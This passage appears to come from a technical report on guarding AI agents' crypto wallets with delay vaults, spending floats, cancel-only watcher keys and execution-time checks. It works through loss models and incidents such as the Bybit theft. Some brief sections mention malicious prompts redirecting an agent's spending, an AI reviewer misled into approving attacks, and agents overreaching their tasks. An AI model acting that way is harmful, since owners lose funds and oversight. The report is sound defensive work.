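The $12,000 loss per theft is an average of two very different outcomes. With a one-day hold, the owner loses $2,000 in about nine thefts out of ten and the whole $100,000 in the tenth. An owner who couldn't afford to lose everything should pay more attention to that one-in-ten chance than to the average.

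The table keeps the watcher active 90% of the time and varies the other two inputs.

| Average time to notice and cancel | 5-minute hold | 1-hour hold | 1-day hold | 3-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $12,400 | $11,800 | $11,800 | $11,800 |
| 30 minutes | $86,500 | $23,700 | $11,800 | $11,800 |
| 4 hours | $98,200 | $80,500 | $12,000 | $11,800 |
| 24 hours | $99,700 | $96,400 | $44,200 | $16,200 |

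How much theft a delay prevents depends on how long the hold is relative to the watcher's response time. A five-minute hold with an automated watcher that responds in one minute on average prevents almost as much theft as a one-day hold with a person who takes four hours on average. An owner who usually takes a day to respond needs a hold of at least three days.

### Sleep, schedules and slow cancellations

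The exponential assumption is unrealistic because people sleep. In the Saturday theft, the owner could not have noticed anything between 2 a.m. and 8 a.m., so a one-hour hold would have achieved nothing.

Checking on a schedule is more predictable. *Phoenix* (2021), which presents a vault contract with formally verified code, states that no unauthorised withdrawal can succeed if the owner checks the vault at least once per delay period. Suppose a watcher checks every eight hours and the theft starts at a random moment. The average wait until the next check is still four hours, as in the main example, but an eight-hour hold now always includes a check. The expected loss is $11,800, compared with $23,700 for the same hold under the exponential assumption. A one-hour hold does worse, because only one theft in eight would be pending during a check. A thief who knew the schedule could avoid that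 risk by starting just after a check.

Owners have less time to react than the full delay, because cancelling also takes time. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a theoretical case in which an owner suspects that someone has tampered with a trading agent. The agent's $50,000 trade has to wait 64 blocks, and the owner's order revoking its trading rights takes about 20 blocks to become final. If the owner sends the order five blocks after the trade, it is final at block 25 and the trade fails. If the owner sends it at block 50, it becomes final around block 70, which may be too late. The owner therefore has about 44 of the 64 blocks to notice the trade and send the order. If the delay were only a few minutes, cancelling could take up most of it.

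The model also covers only one attempt. If the owner cancels a request but leaves the stolen key enabled, the intruder can keep trying. With a one-day hold and a four-hour average, an active watcher misses only one request in 400, but the chance of missing at least one of 100 requests is about 22%.

### How soon do people learn of a theft?

The largest collection of timing data is *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) by Global Ledger, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency. It covers 255 hacks in 2025, with total losses of $4.04 billion. In the fastest case, the stolen funds started moving after two seconds. In about 76% of cases, they moved before anyone had publicly reported the hack, and this share rose from 68.1% in the first half of the year to 84.6% in the second. On average, the funds first moved about 17 hours after the hack, and the public report came after about 36 hours.

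None of these figures measures how long an owner took to notice a theft. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) defines the first movement as the moment funds leave the hacker's own wallet, which happens after the theft is complete. The two-second case therefore shows how quickly a thief began laundering money, not how quickly an owner would have to cancel a queued transfer.

Public disclosure is closer to the input the model requires, but a victim may know of a theft well before the public does. When thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in February 2025, its chief executive learned of the theft about 30 minutes after approving the transaction that allowed it, according to The New York Times' *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025). Crystal Intelligence, another blockchain analytics company, puts Bybit's public statement 95 minutes after the money left.

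The average time to disclosure has since fallen from 37.2 hours in the first half of 2025 to 17.7 hours in the first half of 2026, according to *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (Sypalo and Syrotin, 2026), Global Ledger's update on 224 hacks. The fastest disclosure in the new data took 16 minutes.

If we use these averages as notice times in the model, a one-day hold has a *q* of 48% with the 2025 figure and 74% with the 2026 figure, and the expected losses are about $58,100 and $34,600. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for an owner who receives alerts, because victims often know first. They could also be too optimistic, because a queued request leaves the balance unchanged and so is easier to miss than an empty account, and because the data leave out undisclosed thefts. Individual cases also vary widely around the averages. Global Ledger's *How Fast Is Crypto Laundered?* (2025) warns that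 slow laundering after large hacks can make investigators think they have more time than they do. The data therefore put only a loose bound on *q*.

Recovery rates support the model's assumption that a completed theft is close to a total loss. Victims got back about 7% of the stolen value in 2025 and 10.9% in the first half of 2026. Fast detection without a hold may not be enough. Sypalo and Syrotin describe a theft from THORChain, a network for exchanging tokens, which lost $10.7 million even though automated monitoring stopped trading within minutes.

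### Would a delay have stopped the Bybit theft?

On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from a Bybit Safe wallet that required at least three human signers. Cuesta Cañada argues that a timelock could likely have prevented the theft by revealing the attackers' plan before they could carry it out.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* how the attackers got the signatures. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the website that Bybit's signers used. When a signer approved what looked like a routine transfer, the site sent a different transaction to be signed, then restored the original details. The substitute was a delegate call to a function named `transfer`, which moved no money. It overwrote the address of the program that controlled the wallet, so the wallet would run the attackers' code from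 then on. The signers' own devices probably showed the substitute, but in a form few people could read.

A 24-hour delay would have given a watcher time to read the substitute transaction from the ledger while it was queued. The watcher would have seen a delegate call to an unfamiliar contract with an amount of zero, where Bybit expected a large transfer of ether. That should have raised questions, although Bybit had signed a similar, legitimate delegate call in January.

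A watcher who used the altered website might have seen nothing wrong. Rivas and colleagues point out that the attackers could also have changed what its pages displayed. The signers had just signed a transaction, so they would have expected to see one in the queue, and an alert without details might even have reassured them.

The delay would also have postponed the alarm. Bybit found out within half an hour because the money was already gone, and we can't assume that it would have noticed a queued request as quickly.

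Independent review before signing could have stopped the theft without any delay. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends the two defences separately. It suggests a timelock to give a company time to respond, and it advises signers to verify each transaction on a second, secure computer and compare the result with the hardware wallet's display. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks transactions against the company's policies.

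A review that starts after the last signature needs a delay. The Safe let anyone submit a fully signed transaction, and the attackers submitted this one themselves. Without a delay, a reviewer would have had to finish before they submitted it.

A stricter rule could have made both a delay and monitoring unnecessary. *A Safe Native Solution to the Bybit Hack*, by the blockchain code auditor Ackee, describes a guard that restricts which contracts a Safe wallet may call and whether it may make delegate calls. Ackee says that a delay with monitoring helps a team react, while such a guard can block the transaction completely.

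| Defence | Likely result at Bybit |
|---|---|
| A delay, with the signers checking the queue on the altered website | The theft goes through a day later |
| A delay, with a watcher who decodes the queue independently | The watcher can stop the theft if they understand it in time |
| An independent check before signing, with no delay | The signers refuse, provided they do the check properly |
| A guard that forbids unapproved delegate calls, with no delay | The Safe rejects the transaction |

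Cuesta Cañada's claim is therefore plausible for a delay combined with independent review, but not for a delay alone. The signers had to spot the deception as they signed. A delay would have let one careful person correct their mistake at any time during the next day.

In the model, *q* combines the chance that a watcher looks in time with the chance that they recognise a theft. If the watcher in the main example recognises only half of the thefts, the expected loss with a one-day hold rises from $12,000 to $56,000, and extending the hold to three days saves only about $100. The owner would then do better to improve the alerts, for instance by showing the real recipient and warning about delegate calls.

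### When is a short delay enough?

The Security Alliance, a group of blockchain security specialists, publishes advice for the multi-signature wallets that control protocols and treasuries. In *Timelock Configuration*, Patka, Arone and colleagues write that a long delay isn't necessary and that some timelocks have a delay of zero. They care that the complete transaction appears on the ledger after signing, with a final opportunity to review and cancel it.

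A delay of zero can still help if only a trusted person can execute queued transactions, because that person can read the actual transaction and decide whether to approve it. But if anyone can execute them, as with the Delay Modifier, a thief can queue and execute a transfer almost at once.

*Use Case Specific Requirements*, a fuller version of the advice by Patka, Arone and colleagues, recommends longer waits, with a default minimum of three days, shorter delays for routine changes and longer ones for major upgrades. It says that even a one-hour delay with active monitoring is much better than no delay, but that a timelock without monitoring provides no protection.

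In the model, a one-hour hold prevents most of the expected loss if monitoring is fast. It cuts the expected loss from $100,000 to $23,700 when the average response time is 30 minutes, but only to $80,500 when the average is four hours.

The Security Alliance also wants an outside monitor to report on queued treasury transactions at least 48 business hours before the delay ends. Its default three-day delay doesn't always allow for this. If someone queues a transaction on Friday evening, the delay ends on Monday evening, after only one business day. An owner who relies on an outside reviewer should either choose a longer delay or make sure the reviewer works at weekends.

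### A limit that capped a real loss

The Ronin bridge, which moves tokens between Ethereum and the Ronin blockchain, is the clearest case of a withdrawal limit containing a loss. In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC from it. When the bridge reopened, Ronin had added a daily withdrawal limit and a human review of up to seven days for the largest withdrawals.

On 6 August 2024, an upgrade to the Ronin bridge skipped a setup step. Three Sigma's *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge* explains that this left the number of votes required for a withdrawal at zero, so anyone could withdraw without the operators' approval. Within 49 minutes, a trading bot had withdrawn 3,996 ether. Another took 1,998,046 USDC about half an hour later. Ronin paused the bridge 38 minutes after the first withdrawal.

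The two withdrawals took about $12 million of the more than $850 million held by the Ronin bridge, according to The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024). Ronin told The Block that these were the largest amounts anyone could withdraw in a single transaction and that the limit had prevented further damage. According to Ronin's undated *Withdrawal limits* page, withdrawals of at least 4,000 wrapped ether (a token form of ether) or 2 million USDC go through manual review. Smaller withdrawals share daily caps of 4,500 wrapped ether and 2.5 million USDC.

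The flaw disabled the operators' votes, but the separate limit still worked, which is good evidence for keeping the instant float small. A separate limit could also help protect an agent's wallet if a bug or a planted message got past its other checks.

The Ronin incident is weaker evidence for holds. Nobody tried to make a withdrawal large enough for manual review, so we don't know how well the reviewers would have done. The people who ran the bots were white hats, hackers who look for flaws without intending to keep the money. They notified Ronin and returned the funds for a $500,000 reward. A thief would have had no reason to notify anyone and could have gone on to the bridge's other tokens, each of which had its own cap. The 38 minutes before the pause are therefore a poor guide to how quickly an owner would notice a real theft.

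### Evidence from holds at banks and brokers

Researchers have measured how holds affect thefts from older people in the United States. Many states adopted laws, based on a 2016 model act, that let financial professionals halt a suspicious withdrawal and contact someone the customer trusts. Because states adopted the laws at different times, researchers could compare places that had them with places that didn't yet.

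Carlin, Umar and Yi's *Deputization* (2020) found that suspected cases of elder financial abuse fell by 4% to 6%. A later version, *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, reports 0.3 fewer cases per county per month by the second year and 0.6 fewer by the fourth. The fourth-year drop equals 15% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the counts vary. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* describes that drop as a 15% cut in abuse, which is a different and probably much larger effect.

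Carlin and colleagues (2022) found a drop both in reports to the Treasury and in separate FBI crime data, with a stronger effect on high-value crimes. This makes a real decline more likely, since a fall in reports alone could just mean that professionals had become less willing to file them.

These results don't give us a value for *q*. A professional has to become suspicious before placing a hold, while a delay vault holds every covered transfer. The laws also combine the hold with a call to a trusted person, so the study can't show what the hold achieved by itself.

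The model leaves out deterrence, an effect the study suggests. Rice Business reports that the threat of intervention is often enough to deter abuse. If delay vaults also deter thieves, they would reduce the number of attempts as well as the loss from each one. A thief can read a vault's code before attacking and may prefer an easier target. But an automated attack costs so little that the thief might try anyway and settle for the float.

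### What would a test on agents' wallets need?

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) reports the closest experiment on agents' wallets, but it tests a different defence from a delay. The system simulates each proposed transaction, checks its effects against the owner's policy, and has the smart account enforce conditions on the result, such as a minimum remaining balance. It stopped 131 of 140 harmful scenarios (93.6%) and let through 117 of 120 legitimate ones. An allowlist stopped 71.4% of the harmful scenarios, and simulation alone stopped 57.9%.

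Those scores don't measure how well a delay works, because the test covered checks before signing rather than a watcher's response during a hold. Ghosh also describes state drift, a change in prices or contracts between a check and execution that can make the check outdated. A 24-hour hold leaves much more time for drift than an immediate payment does. A watcher who simulates a request when it enters the queue should therefore simulate it again shortly before the cooldown ends.

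Real incidents don't show how much theft a delay prevents either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) discusses the Grok and Lobstar Wilde cases, and adds that the stranger who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens had asked for only about $320. Such cases show how much an agent can lose, but nobody has counted failed attempts, so we can't compare wallets with and without delays.

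Even with better records, a few huge thefts could skew a comparison of wallets with and without delays. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examined 705 attacks on blockchain projects and found that rare catastrophes accounted for much of the loss. The paper estimates a tail exponent, a measure of how common extreme losses are, of about 1.33. If losses exactly followed a power law with that exponent, the largest 1% of thefts would account for about a third of the total. A study could find that wallets with delays lost less money only because none of them happened to suffer one of those thefts.

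A controlled test would be more informative. Researchers could give owners wallets with test money, queue a few malicious transfers among many honest ones at unannounced times, and record how many of the malicious transfers the owners cancelled before the hold ended. They would also have to count the honest transfers that owners cancelled by mistake.

### Losses that a delay cannot reduce

A delay doesn't protect the instant float. If the float refills every day, a thief can take several times its size before anyone notices.

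For a trading agent, *h* should also include whatever a thief could extract through trades that aren't delayed. Suppose the owner leaves $2,000 for payments, but a flaw in the trading rules exposes another $38,000 to swaps at terrible prices. The expected loss with a one-day hold is then about $46,100 instead of $12,000. A delay on the council's wallet would likewise not have applied to the withdrawals at Drift. The vault also can't prevent losses from honest trades that the agent can make immediately.

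Money also becomes vulnerable again once it leaves the vault, for example in the hot wallets that Bitcoin vaults pay into. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* points out that the owner might discover a theft from a hot wallet only when trying to spend the same money. Refilling the wallet in smaller amounts reduces this loss, but lengthening the delay doesn't.

Finally, a delay does little to stop transfers that the owner has been tricked into wanting. Suppose a fraudster persuades the owner to have the agent invest $50,000 in a fake fund. The alert arrives promptly, but the owner recognises the payment and lets it through. Some people will have second thoughts during the wait, but many won't. The American laws deal with this by letting a professional stop the payment and call someone the customer trusts. A delay vault can do something similar only if its owner has given another person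 the power to cancel transfers.

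## What does waiting cost an agent that trades or pays?

A delay vault holds honest transfers along with thefts, and honest ones are far more common. As a rough indication of the proportion, Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that buyers at one merchant checkout on Base authorised 168,506 payments in August 2026, of which only 109 were cancelled before the seller collected the money. Those buyers were not necessarily agents, but a delay on an agent's wallet will also mostly hold up transfers that nobody wants to stop. How much the owner loses by waiting depends on what the agent does.

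### Payments of a few cents

Agents buy many things that cost a cent or less, most often through x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The agent requests something from a server, such as the text of a web page, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount in stablecoins and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator then submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The exchange takes about a second, according to Bitquery, so a five-minute hold would make the agent wait about 300 times as long.

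OpenZeppelin (2026) reported that x402 recorded 75 million transactions worth $24 million in a recent 30-day period, an average of 32 cents each, but both totals are doubtful. ForkLog's *Bloomberg's AI Agent Transaction Volumes Overestimated by Fifteenfold* dates a $24 million total from x402's own website to the 30 days up to 7 March 2026. For the same period, Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* puts the ledger total at only about $3 million, or $1.6 million without wash trades, in which people pay themselves to inflate the numbers. The transaction count also looks too high. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 25.3 million payments on Base between January and late June 2026 and 49.5 million on the Solana blockchain in just over nine months, which together are still fewer than 75 million.

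The average is also far below a dollar in counts over longer periods, including those in Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* and Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026).

| Count | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, one 30-day period | 75 million | $24 million | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
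| Visa, May 2025 to April 2026, without identified wash and test payments | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Hodge, three blockchains, from May 2025, published September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

The typical payment is even smaller than these averages, which a few large transfers pull up. The analytics company Chainalysis found that more than 87% of x402 payments on Base were for less than 10 cents (reported in Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Bitquery puts the median on Base in August at 0.6 cents.

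The totals are a poor measure of how much AI agents buy. Ling and colleagues found that about 85% of the payments on Base moved between addresses in the same linked group, or from an address to itself. Hodge removed the most suspicious flows and estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining value came from agents. Even so, a delay based on size would probably hardly ever apply to these purchases, because the highest average in the table would have to be about thirty times larger to reach $10, the limit for instant payments in the WAIaaS example.

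Hodge argues that holds and review queues "have nowhere to sit" in x402 because no person decides anything between the agent's signature and the payment. That is true of each purchase, but the owner can still put a hold on the earlier transfer that refills the agent's spending money.

Many tiny payments can also exceed a daily limit. Bitquery describes one wallet on Base that made 13.2 million payments to a single address in 52 days, about three every second, at roughly 0.7 cents each, or about $1,800 a day. The ledger doesn't show whether an AI controls the wallet. Such a wallet would reach a rolling limit of $1,500 a day after about 20 hours. If the account then queued each further payment, it would add about three requests a second, far too many for a person to check, and the queue would soon be longer than the Wormhole Governor's was. The fees would also be out of proportion to the payments.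 Network fees already take about a fifth of a typical payment on Base, and a queued payment needs at least two transactions instead of one. Once the limit is reached, the account should reject small payments and queue one request for more spending money.

### Why a queued swap goes stale

Prices keep changing, so a swap that an agent requests may no longer be worth making when the hold ends. Traders protect themselves by setting a minimum output. If the swap would return less, it fails and the money stays where it was.

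Suppose ether costs $2,500 and an agent queues a swap of $20,000 in USDC for 8 ether, with a one-hour hold. It accepts up to 1% less, so the minimum is 7.92 ether. During the hour the price rises by 3% to $2,575, and the swap fails because $20,000 now buys only 7.77 ether. The agent has missed a gain of $600, and if it tries again it has to wait another hour, during which the price may move again. In a Delay Modifier, the failed swap also blocks the requests behind it until the owner skips it or the price falls enough for the swap to succeed.

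If the price had fallen by 3% instead, the swap would have gone through. A tight minimum therefore hurts an agent that trades on predictions, because its purchases fail when the price rises as predicted and go through when the prediction is wrong.

The agent could accept up to 5% less, which lowers the minimum to 7.6 ether. The swap would then still go through after the 3% rise, but the wide margin exposes it to a sandwich attack, in which somebody buys just before the swap to push the price up and sells just after it. If the market price is still $2,500 when the hold ends, an attacker could take up to 0.4 ether, or $1,000. A public queue makes this easier because everyone can see the size of the trade, its minimum output and when it can be executed. With a Delay Modifier, the attacker can also choose when to execute the swap, since anyone may execute the next request.

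Even a one-hour hold therefore spoils many trades, which is why an exemption for fairly priced swaps matters so much to a trading agent.

### Collateral that can't wait a day

Some agents borrow against their holdings. Lending protocols require collateral worth more than the loan. If the collateral's value falls too far, outsiders may repay part of the loan and take collateral at a discount. This is called liquidation, and it happens automatically.

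Suppose an agent has deposited 10 ether at $2,500 each and borrowed $18,000. The protocol allows liquidation once the loan exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, which happens if ether falls below $2,250. On Monday morning the price drops to $2,300, and the agent requests $4,000 from the vault to repay part of the loan. That payment would lower the liquidation price to $1,750, but the vault won't release the money until Tuesday. Overnight, ether falls another 3% to $2,231. An outsider repays $9,000, half of the loan, and receives $9,450 worth of ether, assuming a 5% liquidation bonus. The owner loses the $450 difference, which the $4,000 payment would have prevented if it had gone through on Monday.

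The owner can exempt repayments from the delay if the account's code checks that the loan belongs to the same account. Without that check, an intruder could borrow money elsewhere and repay their own loan from the vault. The other solution is to borrow less. A loan of $12,000 against the same collateral would be safe until ether fell to $1,500, which would usually leave time for a one-day hold. The agent would, however, have $6,000 less to use.

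### When a day's wait is cheap

Visa distinguishes the tiny payments that programs make to each other from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight. These purchases are larger and less frequent, much like ordinary online shopping.

A one-day hold costs almost nothing on a bill with a due date. If a $60,000 invoice is due in 30 days, the agent can queue the payment when the invoice arrives, and the supplier gets the money weeks early. Even if the hold delays the payment by a full day, a day's interest on $60,000 at 5% a year is about $8. The same applies to payroll, rent and transfers between an organisation's own accounts, which are also known in advance.

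An agent can lose a purchase if the offer expires before the delay ends. An airline may guarantee a fare for only two hours, or a seller may have one machine left and two buyers. The agent could pay a small deposit immediately and queue the rest. With a Delay Modifier, the Safe's owners can also skip the queue by signing an urgent payment themselves. This requires a person's attention, but probably not too much for an owner who makes a $20,000 purchase twice a year.

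Large purchases also benefit most from the chance to cancel. Visa notes that it is unclear who is responsible when an agent buys the wrong thing or a malicious prompt redirects its spending, and that rules for card disputes assume purchases at human speed. Cancelling a payment before it goes through avoids a dispute over who is responsible.

### Conditions that the account checks at execution

A delay gives a person time to review a transaction, but state drift (the change in prices or contracts described earlier) may make the review outdated before the transaction executes. With Ghosh's Proof-Gated Signing, the account itself checks the result when the transaction executes.

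An agent that wants to swap $20,000 in USDC for 8 ether can only propose the swap, because a separate program called the guard holds the signing key. The guard runs the swap on a copy of the blockchain and records what the account would lose and gain. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for counterexamples, to search for any price within 0.5% of a reference price at which the swap would break the owner's policy. In the experiments, the policy allowed a loss of up to 3% of the value sent plus $25.

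If the solver finds none, the guard attaches conditions to the swap. The account may not lose more than 20,000 USDC, it must receive at least 7.92 ether (which allows for a 1% tolerance), and its balance of every other tracked token must not fall. The solver also confirms that any result meeting these conditions would satisfy the policy. The account executes the swap and checks the conditions in a single transaction, and if any condition fails, the network reverses the whole transaction.

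An ordinary minimum output covers only one token in one swap, and the agent sets it, so a misled agent may set it to zero. The guard calculates its own limits and can also check how much a payee receives, which approvals remain afterwards, and who owns the account's contracts.

In Ghosh's 260 scenarios, each Proof-Gated Signing check typically took 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The system prevented 93.6% of the harmful transactions and let through 97.5% of the legitimate ones. Fifty of the 140 harmful scenarios relied on state drift, meaning a change after the check, such as an attacker replacing a pool's code. Simulation without conditions missed all fifty, while no attacker gained anything from them under Proof-Gated Signing.

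The nine harmful scenarios that succeeded were all slow drains. The agent made 20 to 30 swaps in an attacker's pool that paid less than the fair price. Each swap lost about 1.8%, which the policy allowed. A $5,000 budget per session stopped the swaps only after the attacker had taken between $4,530 and $4,760. The budget resets each session, so a patient attacker could repeat the drain. A rolling 30-day limit on such losses would close that gap.

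Fast checks can also block legitimate trades. The three legitimate transactions the guard refused were swaps of more than $100,000. Their actual cost was within the 3% allowance but might have exceeded it at the least favourable price. In a separate test of 200 ordinary transactions, 183 went through when the pools' prices stayed close to the reference price, but only 155 did when prices drifted from it. The guard might therefore refuse an agent's trades just when markets are moving fastest. Ghosh designed the guard and the attacks, and used simplified pools, so the percentages don't predict how the system would perform against real thieves.

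Proof-Gated Signing could replace a delay for most swaps, because the account can test whether it received fair value. Payments are harder to check. Suppose a thief takes over a supplier's email account and sends the agent a false invoice for $15,000, payable to an approved address that the thief now controls. The payment is within the policy's $20,000 limit for that supplier, and the approved address receives the invoiced amount. Only someone who knows that the supplier delivered nothing would object, and they need time to do so. The guard's conditions also don't cover approvals that the owner signs as messages, and an intruder who steals the guard's key can act immediately.

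The two controls work well together, because conditions can prevent harm from changes during the wait. In one group of scenarios, a token's issuer raised the transfer fee after the check, and without a condition on the amount received, the payee got as little as 10% of the payment. The same condition would protect a payment that waits 24 hours. But price conditions need more care. A 1% tolerance set on Monday would make the swap in the earlier example fail after a 3% price change, so a queued swap should use the reference price at the time of execution.

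Reviewers also need to be careful with early simulations. Ghosh asked a language model to judge transactions before signing. It approved two of five attacks that relied on a later change to a pool's code. When Ghosh also gave it simulation results, which showed no problem because the code hadn't changed yet, it approved all five.

### A separate account for spending money

The usual compromise is to give the agent a small float it can spend instantly on data purchases and urgent repayments, and to keep the rest in a delay vault that refills the float and covers everything that can wait. Many owners already treat an agent's wallet as an allowance, though generally without a delay vault behind it. Grigera Naón reported that about 90% of the active x402 wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. New wallets made their first payment a median of 18 minutes after their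 first deposit, so an owner who funds them from a vault needs to request the money the day before.

In *ERC-8199*, a draft Ethereum standard, Kim (2026) proposes a smart account for the agent that is completely separate from the owner's. The owner transfers money to it and can withdraw that money or remove the agent key at any time, while the agent has no rights over the owner's account. Kim advises against funding the agent's account through a token approval, which would link the two accounts again.

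The draft describes the agent's access as "time-gated", meaning that each agent key works only between a start time and an expiry time. Transactions made in that window aren't delayed. If a key is valid from Friday to Monday, an intruder who steals it at 2 a.m. on Saturday can spend the whole balance at once. The draft also lets the owner attach contracts that check each transaction before and after it executes. A developer could perhaps write one that rejects any large transfer that wasn't announced a day earlier, as Optimism's guard does, but the draft doesn't include one.

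*Agentic wallet contracts* describes a similar arrangement on the TON blockchain. The agent creates its own key and the owner deploys a wallet that accepts it. The owner can replace or disable the key, but until then the agent controls everything in that wallet. TON warns that a misbehaving agent can spend the entire balance before the owner reacts, and advises depositing only what the owner can afford to lose. The contracts are an unaudited developer preview, so TON recommends experimenting on a test network.

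Both designs limit a theft to the money in the agent's account. x402 is another reason to keep that account separate from the vault. The agent pays by signing a message, which the facilitator submits to the token's contract, so the payment never passes through the queue. If the vault could sign such messages, an intruder could use them to avoid the delay.

Refills also need monitoring. An intruder with the agent key may request $50,000 from the vault to the agent's own account, which looks less suspicious than a payment to a stranger but is just as dangerous. A fixed refill amount makes such a request easier to spot.

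### How large should the float be?

A longer delay gives the watcher more time, but it also means that the agent needs more money to last until the next refill. If the agent spends up to *s* dollars a day and each refill takes *T* days to arrive, the float must be

*h* = *s* × *T*

An agent that spends up to $1,500 a day must keep $750 outside the vault to cover a 12-hour withdrawal delay, or $4,500 to cover a three-day delay. A thief can take all of this money immediately because the delay doesn't apply to it.

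The loss model from the previous section can show where the balance lies. For a $100,000 account with a watcher who is always active and takes an average of four hours to notice and cancel a theft, the expected loss is

*h* + (100,000 − *h*) × exp(−*T* / *m*)

where *m* is the four-hour average and *T* is now in hours too. For a 24-hour delay, the float is $1,500 and the vault holds $98,500. The chance that the watcher is too late is exp(−24 / 4), or about 0.25%. The expected loss from the vault is 0.25% of $98,500, about $240, and adding the float gives $1,740.

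| Delay | Float | Expected loss from the vault | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | $250 | $36,700 | $36,950 |
| 8 hours | $500 | $13,470 | $13,970 |
| 12 hours | $750 | $4,940 | $5,690 |
| 24 hours | $1,500 | $240 | $1,740 |
| 36 hours | $2,250 | $10 | $2,260 |
| 48 hours | $3,000 | Less than $1 | $3,000 |
| 72 hours | $4,500 | Less than $1 | $4,500 |

The total is lowest with a delay very close to 24 hours. Each additional hour adds $62.50 to the float. Going from 23 hours to 24 reduces the expected loss from the vault by about $70, which is more than the added float, but going from 24 to 25 reduces it by only about $54. The exact choice matters little, since any delay between 20 and 30 hours keeps the total below $1,950. A delay that is much too short raises the total far more than one that is much too long.

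These figures are illustrative. The best delay depends mainly on how quickly the watcher responds. If the average response takes one hour, the best delay is about seven and a half hours and the expected loss is about $520. If it takes 12 hours, the best delay is about 58 hours and the expected loss is about $4,390. Doubling the agent's spending changes the best delay less, shortening it to about 21 hours, but raises the expected loss to about $3,140.

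If the watcher is active only 90% of the time, the expected loss at 24 hours rises to about $11,570, but the best delay stays the same.

The calculation assumes that the agent can't predict its spending and requests a refill only as it uses the money. An agent with steady costs can keep a smaller float. Under a three-day delay, it could queue $1,500 every day, so that three refills are always pending and one arrives each morning. The float would then never need to exceed $1,500, instead of $4,500. If someone stole the agent's key, however, the owner would have to cancel all three refills before they reached the compromised account.

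Regular checks also allow a smaller float. If a watcher reliably checks every eight hours, the owner could set a nine-hour delay and keep a float of about $560. The watcher would then have at least an hour to cancel a theft. If they recognise and cancel it within that hour, the thief gets only the float.

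## Who can watch the queue, and with what powers?

An owner can watch a delay vault's queue personally or give the job to co-signers, a monitoring company, a simple program or a second AI model. Nobody seems to have compared these options for agents' wallets. The closest evidence comes from people who supervise coding agents, from Bitcoin's Lightning network, and from services that look for attacks on trading and lending protocols.

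### Five possible watchers

| Watcher | Information available | Response time | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner with a phone alert | The alert and everything the owner knows about the agent's work | Minutes when awake, hours when asleep | The owner ignores or misreads the alert |
| Group of co-signers | The queue and whatever the owner shares | As fast as the first member to respond, if one may cancel alone | Each member assumes that another has checked |
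| Monitoring company | The public ledger and the company's lists of suspicious addresses | Seconds or minutes, according to the companies | The company can't tell which invoices are real |
| Automated rule | Only the data its author chose | Seconds | A theft fits the rule, or an honest payment breaks it |
| Second AI model | The transaction and any documents the owner supplies | Seconds or minutes | The text that misled the agent also misleads the model |

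The owner usually knows the most about a payment but may be asleep when it enters the queue. Co-signers in other time zones can cover those hours, but they can all be deceived at once, as at Bybit, where every signer relied on the same altered website. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) advises against having people review work when they benefit from its approval. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on a purchase shouldn't be the only person who can cancel the payment.

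An automated rule might cancel every delegate call and any payment above $5,000 to an address that isn't on the supplier list. Such a rule works at any hour, but writing good rules is hard. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with people supervising agents that sometimes did more than their task required. In the first 94 participants, those who wrote permission rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who judged each action as it came up. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules, so the true gap could be from about 10 to 40 points.

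A second AI model can compare a payment with an invoice, which a fixed rule can't easily do. It should not be a copy of the agent's own model, and it needs good information. The AI reviewers in Ghosh's study approved attacks that had looked harmless in an early simulation.

### A key that can cancel but not spend

A watcher's key has to be ready at any hour, often on a server connected to the internet, where a thief may reach it. If the key could also send money, every extra watcher would give thieves another way to steal. A thief who steals a key that can only cancel withdrawals can't take any money with it. Even if the thief also has the agent key, they still have to wait out the cooldown, during which any other watcher can cancel the theft.

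A stolen or misused cancel-only key can still do a lot of harm by blocking every payment. Suppose an agent spends $1,500 a day and relies on a daily refill. If an attacker cancels each refill, the agent runs out of money within about a day, and the owner's suppliers and staff go unpaid. The attacker could demand a ransom to stop, or cancel a loan repayment and profit from the liquidation.

Optimism's rising cancellation threshold keeps an attacker from cancelling their own removal indefinitely, but it only works with a group of owners. A single owner could use a contract that lets each canceller stop any request except its own removal. The removal should still wait in the queue, and there must be at least two cancellers, so that if a thief tries to remove an honest one, another can cancel the removal.

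The owner could also give some watchers a weaker power, such as adding 24 hours to a transfer's wait, once per transfer. A false alarm or a dishonest watcher could then delay a payment by at most a day. The owner would use the extra day to investigate and, if necessary, cancel the transfer. This power seems to suit a monitoring company or an AI model, whose alarms often need checking.

### What does a watcher need to know about a transfer?

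A watcher first needs the decoded transaction, which shows the real recipient, the amount and any change to the account's permissions. People supervising coding agents often lack the equivalent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets every command in the script run.

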